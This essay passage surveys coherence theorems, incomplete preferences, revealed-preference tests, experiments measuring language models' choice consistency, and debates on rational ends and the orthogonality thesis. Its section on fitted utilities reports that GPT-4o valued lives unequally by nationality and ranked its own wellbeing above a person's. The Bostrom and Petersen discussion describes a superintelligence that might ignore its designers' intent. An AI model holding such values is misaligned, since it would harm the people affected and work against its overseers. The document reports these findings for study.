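The pumps seem to show that an agent must act as if it had a utility function if it is to avoid dominated choices. Yudkowsky believes that a large family of "coherence theorems" supports this conclusion, though he notes that his own examples are intuitive arguments and not proofs. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no such theorem exists, and went through the usual candidates:

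- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links expected utility to a set of axioms, but it contains nothing about dominated choices.
- Dutch book arguments do concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss. They restrict an agent's degrees of belief, however, and not its preferences.
- Abraham Wald's complete class theorem does connect expected utility with avoiding dominated choices, but it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

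Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose that an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would tip the balance. But it may still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar, even though it prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. No utility function can represent it, because the album's number would have to equal two different numbers. (A committee whose members can each veto a change may have gaps of the same kind.)

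Such an agent also seems vulnerable to a money pump. It starts with the egg and the dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar.

The agent can avoid this by following a rule about its past choices: *if I have turned down an option, I will not choose anything I like less.* Since it has given up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album. The agent never has to act against a preference to follow this rule, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can plan ahead. Without that foresight, it could turn something down and later find that only worse options remain, but Thornley would blame such a loss on its ignorance, not its preferences.

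Sami Petersen proved more general results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He distinguishes pumps that force an agent to lose, because it prefers each step, from pumps that only permit it to lose. The pizza pump forces a loss, while the pump with the egg and the album only permits one. Under Petersen's rule, the agent considers whole plans and picks an acceptable one, excluding any plan to which it previously preferred another acceptable plan. He proves that this protects the agent from both kinds of pump, even under uncertainty.

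One of Thornley's critics, in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, called the title simply wrong because the theorems exist and are relevant to coherence. The critic also found completeness reasonable, and asked for a realistic example of a highly intelligent and economically useful system without complete preferences.

Another critic offered a short theorem about an agent that has a price, positive or negative, for every move from one situation to another. If nobody can profit by leading the agent around a circle, and it would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, then it must demand payment to go from C to A. Otherwise its payments around the circle would add up to more than zero. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem but replied that it rules out only preferences that go in a circle. The theorem also assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every move.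 The two agreed that agents with complete and transitive preferences must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated choices, so the remaining dispute is whether capable agents will have complete preferences.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen's rule only moves the problem to an earlier point, because an agent that picks a whole plan at the start in effect completes its preferences at that moment. Petersen discusses a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to choose the water. We can infer from its walk which plan it picked, but not that it prefers hay.

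The egg and the album matter more to the question of waste than the mule does. An agent that ends up with the egg alone, when it could have kept the egg and the dollar, has wasted a dollar by its own preferences, even though it has no utility function. An observer would also have to know the agent's history to recognize the waste, because swapping the album for the egg is harmless if the agent started with the album but wasteful if it started with the egg and the dollar.

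Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a dominated choice for an agent with gaps in its preferences. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. Each box offers an even chance of the egg or the album, but the left box also contains the dollar, so it seems clearly better. Yet however the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the actual contents of the two boxes. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that rationality requires preferring the better chances, and therefore the left box. They reject a rival principle that permits taking the right box because the agent is certain not to end up with the contents it likes less.

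### Whether the loss is bad for the agent

Grace remarks in a footnote that an incoherent creature may have no reason, by its own standards, to change. The diner ends her evening with the same slice and one penny less, which is worse if she compares the end directly with the start. But if she compares them step by step, every trade was an improvement. We call the result a loss because we rely on the direct comparison, and it is unclear why she should do the same.

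An inconsistency can spread to everything else an agent values. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will then swap $2 for an apple and the apple for $1 without minding either trade. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to the agent, the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples. By following such links far enough, we could show that the agent values almost anything at almost any amount, so it has as much reason to become less consistent as to become more consistent.

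This objection shows that there is no overall ranking by which the diner did badly. But calling the penny wasted doesn't require an overall ranking. Given the same slice, she prefers to have the penny, and she could have had both the slice and the penny. She has no preference for the slice alone over the slice with the penny. The step-by-step comparison produces that ranking only by assuming that her preferences carry over from one pair to the next, and hers don't.

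Her preferences don't determine where she should stop. If she keeps the mushroom slice, she passes up the pineapple, for which she would gladly pay a penny, and if she stops at pineapple, she passes up the onion. The money pump shows one thing she should not have done, but whatever she does instead, she will prefer something else.

### Waste without a full utility function

We can recognize some waste without knowing an agent's utility function, and even if the agent has none. We need a list of things the agent wants more of, and some reason to think the list has stayed the same. A use of resources is wasteful if another available use would have given the agent more of one thing on the list and no less of the others.

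This standard doesn't settle most disputes. Each way of dividing the neighbours' ten litres of oil between stove and lamp gives either more heat or more light than any other given way, so none is dominated. If someone pours a litre into a ditch, both neighbours can call it a waste without agreeing on how much light is worth how much heat.

The claim that waste exists only by the standard of some *utility function* is therefore too strong. It should refer to preferences, which may be incomplete or even partly circular. The pizza pump does not show that waste can exist without any preferences. We seem to recognize the waste without knowing the diner's goals only because we assume that she, like nearly everyone, wants money.

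## Testing choices for consistency in people and language models

When economists measure how rational someone's choices are, they make much the same assumption, that people want more of what they buy. Their only other assumption about the person's tastes is that they stay the same during the test. They offer the person the same goods at several sets of prices and check whether the purchases contradict each other.

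### Revealed preference

If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. Paul Samuelson introduced an axiom based on this idea in 1938. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains of purchases in 1950, Sydney Afriat proved the central theorem in 1967, and Hal Varian set out methods for testing it on real data in 1982.

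Bundle x is *directly revealed preferred* to bundle y if the agent bought x when y cost no more. It is *revealed preferred* to z if a chain of such purchases connects them, for example if x is directly revealed preferred to y and y to z. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, then x cost at least as much as y when the agent bought y. An agent that breaks this rule could have bought x instead, which it likes at least as much as y, and spent the savings on more goods.

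Suppose an agent buys bread and oil on two occasions. Bread costs 2 and oil costs 1 on the first occasion, and the prices are swapped on the second.

| Prices (bread, oil) | Cost of 4 loaves and 2 litres | Cost of 2 loaves and 4 litres | What the agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | 8 | 4 loaves and 2 litres |
| (1, 2) | 8 | 10 | 2 loaves and 4 litres |

Each time, the agent spends 10 when the other bundle costs only 8, so each bundle is revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP. If the agent likes the first bundle at least as much as the second, it wasted money on the second occasion, when it paid 10 for the second bundle although the first cost 8. If it likes the second bundle more, it wasted money on the first occasion. So we know it wasted at least 2, even without knowing which bundle it prefers.

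By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a utility function, increasing in every good, that rates each purchased bundle at least as high as any other the agent could afford. Without the requirement that utility be increasing, any purchases would pass, because a function that gives every bundle the same number would fit them.

The proof turns the search for a utility function into a search for numbers. Each purchase t gets a utility u and a positive number λ, which stands for the marginal value of money on that occasion. The numbers must satisfy

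uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle s − cost of bundle t, at the prices of purchase t)

for every pair of purchases. In other words, a bundle can be better than the one the agent bought only if it cost more, and only by as much as the extra money was worth. In the example, the other bundle always costs 2 less, so u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. The first condition makes u₂ smaller than u₁ and the second makes it larger, so no numbers will do.

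### The efficiency index

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so a person who slips once in 25 purchases fails it just like someone who buys at random. Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI) measures how far the purchases are from passing. We shrink every budget to the same share e, between 0 and 1, and compare the agent's bundle only with bundles that fit within the smaller budget. The index is the largest e at which the purchases pass GARP.

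In the example, a share of 0.9 leaves a budget of 9. The other bundle costs only 8, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8, the budget is 8, which is exactly what the other bundle costs. The choices no longer conflict because the agent could be indifferent between the two bundles, so the index is 0.8.

This means that some utility function fits the purchases if we allow the agent to waste up to 20% of its budget. Suppose its utility is the number of loaves multiplied by the number of litres. Both bundles then have a utility of 8, and the agent could have reached that utility by spending 8 instead of 10 on each occasion. Under any other utility function that increases with both goods, the agent wasted at least 20% of its budget on one of the two occasions. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends interpreting the index as a measure of wasted cost,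 though other economists have criticized this interpretation.

Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that the index can equal 1 even when the choices violate GARP, if a bundle the agent passed over would have cost exactly its whole budget. Experimenters can avoid such ties by drawing prices at random.

The index can understate how much an agent wastes, because it uses whichever utility function makes the agent's choices look most efficient. An agent that scores 1 may still have wasted most of its money, judged by its real preferences.

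### Dutch households

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran an experiment of this kind with 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions online. In each one, they divided a budget between two accounts, where a point in one account usually cost more than a point in the other. A computer then picked one account, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, the researchers paid each person for one of the 25 decisions, at €0.25 a point.

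The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions. High-income people scored 3.3 percentage points higher than low-income people, and the young scored 5.1 points higher than the old.

Households also had 15–19% more wealth when the person who managed their finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency, after the researchers allowed for income, education, occupation and family structure. Adding the household's income from earlier years barely changed this. Choi and colleagues conclude that the experiment measures an ability to make good decisions that also matters in everyday life. That is plausible, but the main comparison covered only 517 households, and it can't show that consistency made them richer, because people who are careful with points may simply be careful with savings too.

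The experiment also shows that a person can get a perfect score and still choose badly. Someone who puts every point in the first account, whatever the prices, scores 1, because these choices maximize the points in that account. But both accounts are equally likely to pay out, so when points in the first account cost twice as much, this person gets an even chance of 50 points instead of an even chance of 100. Only 29 of the 1,182 people chose almost entirely in this way, but many others made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

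To detect it, the researchers added a mirror image of every decision, with the prices and the chosen amounts swapped between the accounts. Someone who cares only about the money should be equally happy with either version. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The lower score reflects more waste, but only because the researchers had added the assumption that people don't care which account pays them.

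### Language models with a budget

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave the same test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the large language model that then powered ChatGPT. In each of four domains, the model completed 25 tasks, each time dividing 100 points between two goods, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. The four pairs of goods were two risky assets, payments now and in a month, payments to the model and to a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. The researchers also tested 347 people, and ran versions that changed only how they presented the choices.

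| Domain | People, usual wording | GPT-3.5, usual wording | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the usual wording, "1 point buys so many units", the model was more consistent than people. Changing this to "1 unit costs so many points" leaves every budget the same, but the model's scores fell well below those of people. People also became less consistent, but by a smaller amount. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an unfamiliar format the model may have used phrases that are common in its training text, such as an equal split.

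Two years later, some models showed little of this weakness. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and social tasks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both averaged 1.000 for risk, while two much smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 0.980 and 0.953. Asking for multiple-choice answers lowered the scores of the two small models but not of the large ones. Giving a model a persona, such as an occupation, had no significant effect on consistency, but it did change how the models played economic games in a second set of experiments. Because each score covers a single conversation, a model could score close to 1 in each of two personas while having different preferences in each.

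Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on choices between investment portfolios. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter. When one portfolio had both a higher expected return and less risk, every model favoured it in every comparison. After correcting for the order of the options, Buchanan and Foster found that between 86% and 100% of preferences among three portfolios were consistent, meaning they did not run in a circle.

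The models did worse when something irrelevant changed. When offered two identical portfolios, most models nearly always chose the one with the same letter label. This does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others changed how strongly the models favoured one of the original two. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. So the order of the models' preferences was fairly stable, but their strength, which matters for choices between gambles, was not.

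All twelve models were risk-averse, to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster then trained one version of Llama to be nearly indifferent to risk and another to be more risk-averse, and each version's choices closely matched its target. Neither attitude is more consistent, so the researchers could not have used a consistency test to decide which one to train.

### Utility functions fitted to a model's answers

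Choices about how to spend a budget of points cover a small part of what an agent might care about. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between the two outcomes in pairs drawn from a list of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

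They then fitted a utility function that allows for inconsistent answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

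Such utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples of options produced a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The utility of a lottery was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes than in smaller models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

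The fitted functions also gave exchange rates between outcomes. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The curves behind these rates often fitted very well, so such values can be coherent and still objectionable. Andrews writes that consistent agents in general have beliefs and a utility function, but "both could be terrible".

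### Choices that change with the wording

A function that fits one set of answers may not predict the next set. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They kept 100 of these "ladders" and asked models to compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, repeating each question 20 times. If a model prefers one version to an unrelated outcome, it should be at least as likely to prefer a better version to that outcome.

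On average, 59.5% of the ladders passed this test against a given outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.1% when it could reason before answering. When the same models compared the steps directly, they agreed with the order of the steps 97% of the time, so their choices in the test often contradicted their own direct comparisons.

The test is strict, since a ladder fails if one step wins 10 of its 20 comparisons and the next step wins 9. On a looser measure, the answers followed a rising curve closely, with an average fit of 0.93 out of 1. The models therefore tended to prefer better outcomes, but they did not have the exact ranking that a utility function requires. Reasoning helped OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models more than size did. The smallest model passed 58% of the time with reasoning, while the largest passed 41% of the time without it.

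Context can change a model's preferences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, asking for some directly and others as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Rankings of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn a rate of ten lives to one into about 25 to one, or four to one. Paraphrasing the question had a much smaller effect.

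Whether this counts as inconsistency depends on whose preferences the answers express. A novelist doesn't contradict herself when two of her characters disagree, and a model writing a Reddit post may be choosing what suits a Reddit post. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model one role and testing for consistency within it. This is a fair way to test the role, but we can't infer from a high score what the model will choose in another role.

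The variation may also have some structure. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats a single model's repeated answers as a mixture of several hidden rankings, which predicts its choices better than one ranking does. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that a single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of 60 sets of moral choices from five models. GPT-5.2 had the highest share, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a single ranking. The results depended on how severe the cases were and on the order of the options.

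Even a stable ranking of outcomes may not affect what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) estimated how various models ranked outcomes, then gave them pairs of writing tasks. The tasks in each pair differed only in whether success would bring about an outcome the model ranked high or one it ranked low. Other models judged the results without knowing which was which, and found the work no better when the promised outcome was one that the model that wrote it preferred. The fitted utilities predicted which outcome a model would pick when asked, but not how hard it would work for that outcome.

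## Whether preferences themselves can be irrational

A model that always traded ten American lives for one Japanese life could pass all these consistency tests, because they check only how an agent's choices fit together. Many people would say something is wrong with the preference itself. David Hume would have denied that reason could find fault with it. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) quotes his claim that there is nothing unreasonable in preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

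Hume allowed that a desire can rest on a false belief, as when someone wants to drink from a bottle of bleach because he thinks it holds water. Even then, he held that only the belief is unreasonable, not the desire. On this *instrumental* view, agents use reason to choose means, and no final end (something an agent wants for its own sake) is irrational in itself. Most decision theorists who follow Hume add only that an agent's preferences must be consistent with one another, a position Mamou calls moderate Humeanism.

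If the instrumental view is right, an agent's use of resources can be irrationally wasteful only relative to its own preferences. If the view is wrong, a use that satisfies those preferences perfectly might still be wasteful, because the agent wants the wrong things.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit described a man who cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. In the passage, quoted in *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016), the man would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone. He has no false beliefs, and he agrees that he is the one who will suffer.

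Parfit thought this preference was irrational. The greater pain is a reason to avoid the Tuesday operation, and the day of the week is no reason to choose it, so the man prefers what he has most reason to avoid. A follower of Hume will deny that the greater pain gives him a reason to avoid the operation. On the instrumental view, pain gives the man a reason only if he cares about avoiding it, and he doesn't care about Tuesday's pain.

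The instrumentalist can also look for a hidden inconsistency. Petersen discusses Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street, who books painful surgery for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, though by then she will know every detail of the plan.

Hortense can lose money even without the thugs. Suppose the hospital has an anaesthetist only on Wednesdays. On Monday she pays a penny to move her operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning she pays another to move it back. She has lost two pennies, and her operation is still on Wednesday. An instrumentalist can criticize this without criticizing her indifference to Tuesdays.

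But the loss comes from the change in her preferences at midnight, and Richard Chappell notes in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that this change complicates the case. To keep the change but remove its costs, suppose Hortense has to make a final choice on Monday that she can't alter later. She chooses the agony, spends nothing on thugs or fees, and gets what she wants by Monday's preferences. Anyone who still thinks she made a mistake on Monday is criticizing her end, not her means.

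Street also described a creature whose indifference is coherent. Every Tuesday its psychology changes so that it still feels pain but is calm about it. Petersen agrees that this is coherent, but only because we can see the creature as always avoiding the distress that pain normally causes. That is an ordinary thing to want, so the example doesn't show that the indifference of Parfit's man is coherent.

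A lack of information doesn't explain the man's preference. Hume could blame the man's beliefs if he didn't grasp what Tuesday's pain would be like, but he lives through a Tuesday every week. The man Parfit described would keep his preference even if he vividly remembered the last one.

The instrumentalist's remaining reply is that the preference is merely strange, and that we mistake strangeness for a fault. Some familiar preferences about time look arbitrary too. In another of Parfit's cases, a patient wakes up in hospital and learns that she either had a painful four-hour operation yesterday or will have a painful one-hour operation tomorrow. Most people would rather have had the longer one already, although this means more pain over their lives, and many philosophers find the preference perfectly rational. If it can matter to us whether a pain is past or future, why can't it matter to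 someone else whether it falls on a Tuesday? An opponent will answer that yesterday's pain is over, while Tuesday's is still to come. That seems right to most people, but it relies on a judgement about which differences deserve concern, and the instrumentalist denies that such judgements can be made by reason.

### A saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When we ask what for, he answers that he doesn't want it for anything; he just wants it. Anscombe expected us to keep looking for something he finds desirable about the mud, such as what it feels like or what it stands for. If he insists there is nothing, she thought, his claim to want it makes no sense.

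An instrumentalist can reply that reasons have to stop somewhere, since the first neighbour may be unable to say what warmth is for, and nobody objects to that. But she can say that warmth is pleasant, which Anscombe would accept as an answer, while the man with the mud won't say that the mud is pleasant.

The man's trades may still be orderly. Suppose he gives up his lunch for the mud, prefers a full saucer to a half-full one, and won't swap the mud for sand. He then has preferences in the sense that he makes these choices, and a utility function can summarize them. If he pays $5 for mud that the shop next door sells for $1, he has wasted $4, as long as he also wants money. Anscombe challenges the further step of inferring from this pattern of choices a desire that would make sense of it.

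### Which differences may count

A moderate Humean criticizes preferences only for being inconsistent. John Broome argued that even this requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable. His example was Maurice, whose circle disappeared once we counted a cowardly stay at home and an ordinary one as two outcomes. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows how to do the same with any circle:

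1. An agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.
2. We split A into two outcomes, "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C".
3. The agent now ranks the first of these above B, B above C, and C above the second.

If any difference between two outcomes is enough to count them as distinct, no pattern of choices can violate transitivity, so the requirement rules nothing out. The triviality objection relies on the same freedom to distinguish outcomes.

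Filipović's own example is Herb, an investor who wants only a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. His preferences become transitive if "Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer" and "Fiat when Volkswagen is not on offer" count as different options, though they still seem circular.

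Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only when the difference could justify preferring one to the other. Cowardice might count as such a difference, while the name of the other company on the list presumably would not. But this rule implies that some preferences are irrational in themselves, which a Humean cannot accept. Broome concluded, in a passage Mamou quotes, that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". An extreme Humean permits any pattern of preferences.

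Mamou replies that consistency can be judged only after someone has described the outcomes, and that decision theorists assume the description includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can't say that the list of three outcomes and the list of four are both complete in this sense. Once he settles on one, the requirement is either met or not. Filipović answers that Herb does care which shares he is turning down, so his complete list has four outcomes and he meets the requirement.

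We may be able to limit the distinctions without judging what is worth caring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* mentions the option of choosing whichever description best balances fit and simplicity across all of an agent's attitudes. We can test the finer description against Maurice's other preferences. On that description, his favourite outcome is staying home when the alternative was Rome, and going to the mountains ranks third. He gets his favourite if the travel agent offers him home or Rome, but only his third choice if she offers home or the mountains. So he should be willing to pay her to make the first offer instead of the second, and if he won't, the finer description doesn't fit him. Herb should likewise pay to choose between Fiat and Renault instead of Fiat and Volkswagen. Splitting the outcomes again could explain either man's refusal to pay,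 but each split makes it harder to believe that the description captures what he cares about.

A Humean can therefore give consistency some content by asking what an agent *does* care about, but has to accept Herb's preferences if he pays. Filipović considers limits of this kind too permissive, but finds Broome's rule hard to apply. Suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to visit any. We can decide whether silliness separates two outcomes only if we know whether it makes one of them worse, and then we would hardly need the rule. Filipović suggests giving up the finer descriptions and accepting that transitivity is required in some domains and not in others.

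### What a preference is

Neo-Humeans say that a rational choice maximizes expected utility, and that utility measures how strongly the agent prefers one thing to another. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Ralph Wedgwood argues that this account fails by its own standards. He considers three things that "preference" could mean and concludes that none of them supports the account.

If a preference is a *liking*, then preferences are partial and often conflict, even in a rational person. Someone may like a friend's company because the friend is witty and dislike it because he is callous. Such feelings don't form a single ranking.

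A preference could be understood as a *choice*. Suppose a rational person is willing to choose either a career in the army or one in the church. She is then offered a third option, the same army career with $500 more in salary. She now rules out the original army career but not the church. On Wedgwood's definition, she prefers the church to the original army career when all three options are available, but not when only the original two are. No utility function can represent this, because a utility function gives each option the same number whatever else is available.

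Finally, a preference could be a *judgement* that one option is better. Suppose she is 51% confident that A is better than B, but thinks that A would be better by only 1 unit, while B, if it is the better one, would be better by 100. She should choose B, although she thinks A is probably better, because B's expected goodness is higher by 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 1 = 48.49 units. But then her beliefs about what is good determine what she should choose, and preferences and utility are redundant. Wedgwood accepts this result and holds that a rational choice maximizes expected "choiceworthiness", a kind of goodness that an agent can be wrong about.

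The argument about careers is less decisive than it looks. Wedgwood himself describes a method that represents an agent by a set of utility functions and permits any option that ranks highest on at least one of them. Some functions in the set can rank both army careers above the church and others can rank the church above both, while all of them rank the better-paid army career above the original. The original can then rank highest when the church is the only alternative, but never when the better-paid army career is also available, which matches her choices. If preferring one option to another requires every function to rank it higher, she does not prefer the church to the original army career in either case.

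Wedgwood also sets aside the economists' practice of inferring preferences from behaviour, which he thinks may be useful for prediction. His critique is therefore mostly compatible with using a utility function to summarize choices, but it counts against the further claim that a choice is rational because it maximizes that function.

### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that even if some ends are irrational, we shouldn't rely on a sufficiently intelligent agent to give them up. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. For example, an artificial mind could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have room for a complicated goal,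 and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He takes no position on whether Parfit's man is irrational, because the man could still be excellent at all three. Hume's view that beliefs alone never supply a motive supports the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be very intelligent without forming those beliefs.

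Petersen, replying to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, thinks that intelligence and goals are harder to separate than Bostrom suggests. The goal of making paperclips, for example, leaves open whether staples count, or clips that are 20 nanometres long, or clips that could never hold any paper because the machine has turned all the paper into clips. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so a superintelligence would have to work out for itself what its goal was.

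It is unclear how a machine could learn to revise its final goals. If it revises a final goal for a reason, that reason seems to appeal to a further standard, which was then its real goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma". His solution is for the machine to look for the interpretation of its goal that best fits its beliefs and other aims. This coherence can guide its reasoning, but is too formal to be a goal itself.

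Petersen then extends coherence beyond a single agent. Hortense's plans fail because she treats her future self as an enemy. Software can copy itself, so a superintelligence would see no sharp line between its future self and a successor with the same goals. Looking backwards, it would also see no sharp line between itself and the people who designed it, so it would interpret "paperclips" as they did, to mean useful ones. The designers' goals are connected to other people's in the same way, so the superintelligence would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is close to ethical reasoning.

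The first half of this argument is more convincing than the second. A vague goal does need interpreting, but the machine could choose any precise definition, such as steel clips between two and five centimetres long, and still be coherent. It might also know what its designers meant and have no motive to care. Petersen himself cites Allan Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula who aims to maximize suffering. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and concedes that if a simple, exact goal is enough to produce a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble".

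### Two standards for "economical"

Suppose Parfit is right that ends can be rationally criticized. Then a use of resources can be judged economical or wasteful by two standards. By the relative standard, it is wasteful if another available use would better serve the preferences the agent *has*, and by the second, if another would better serve the preferences the agent *has reason to have*. Hortense's saving on anaesthetic is economical by her preferences on Monday but wasteful by the second standard, because she saves a little money and suffers hours of agony.

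The second standard can't replace the relative one. Someone who pays $5 for mud he could get for $1 makes a mistake that his neighbour, who pays $1, does not, even if neither has any reason to want mud. We also need the relative standard to predict what an agent will do, since a paperclip maximizer will economize on steel to make more paperclips whether or not paperclips are worth making.

The second standard may not be a standard of rationality. In the abstracts collected in *Publications to 5 July 2023*, Broome (2023) holds that whether a person is rational depends only on her mind, while whether she does what she ought to do can also depend on other things. If so, an agent could be fully rational and still spend its resources on something it ought not to pursue.

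The more ends the second standard rules out, the more disputes about waste it would settle. It might rule out indifference to Tuesdays and the desire for mud, but wanting a warm house or a light to read by is not obviously wrong. The standard would not settle the two neighbours' dispute unless reason also determines how much heat a given amount of light is worth.

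## Combining many preferences by a weighted sum

Someone who wants both light and warmth has to decide whether to burn each litre of oil for one or the other, even if reason can't determine how much light is worth a given amount of warmth. A weighted sum describes an agent that always trades one utility for another at the same rate. Whether this fits a real agent depends partly on what its sub-preferences are.

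### Attributes, drives and selves

A sub-preference may be a concern for one *attribute* of outcomes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone looking for a flat who cares only about its size, location and cost. She gives each attribute a number and adds the numbers.

A sub-preference may also be a *drive* within a mind. Someone choosing between fries and salad may crave the fries but think she ought to have the salad. The textbook suggests using one function for her cravings and another for her moral convictions. These two drives can pull her in opposite directions over the same plate of fries, whereas size and cost are different facts about a flat.

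Finally, it may belong to a *self at a time*. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, in which the current self can decide for all of them. Richard Pettigrew (2017), in an early draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of Erik, who will get a trip to a high-octane theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 into his pension this month. He would love the trip now, but probably won't at ninety.

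### When values can be added

Lists of pros and cons are a familiar way to add up attributes. In the textbook's example, flat A is small, central and costs £800 a month, while flat B is larger, suburban and costs £600. The flat-hunter gives A +2 for location, −1 for size and −3 for cost, a total of −2. B gets −2, +3 and −1, a total of 0, so she should take B. She then adds two lines, "short commute" and "can get up later", each worth +1 for A and −1 for B. Now A wins by 0 to −2, but only because she has counted location three times.

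The attributes on the list therefore have to be independent in a sense economists call *separability*. Preferences are *weakly separable* if the ranking of outcomes that differ in only one attribute never depends on the other attributes. For example, she prefers paying £400 to paying £500 whatever the flat's size and location. They are *strongly separable* if the ranking of outcomes that differ in several attributes also never depends on the attributes they share.

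Suppose that she prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 square metres at the beach among flats costing £500, but the reverse among flats costing £400. This violates strong separability, and no sum can represent it. Both flats in each pair cost the same, so the cost cancels out. The first preference requires the numbers for "50 square metres" and "central" to add up to more than those for "40 square metres" and "beach", and the second requires them to add up to less.

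Gérard Debreu proved the converse in 1960. If preferences over at least three attributes are complete, transitive and strongly separable, and meet certain technical conditions, then some sum represents them. With only two attributes, such as warmth and light, the theorem needs a stronger condition.

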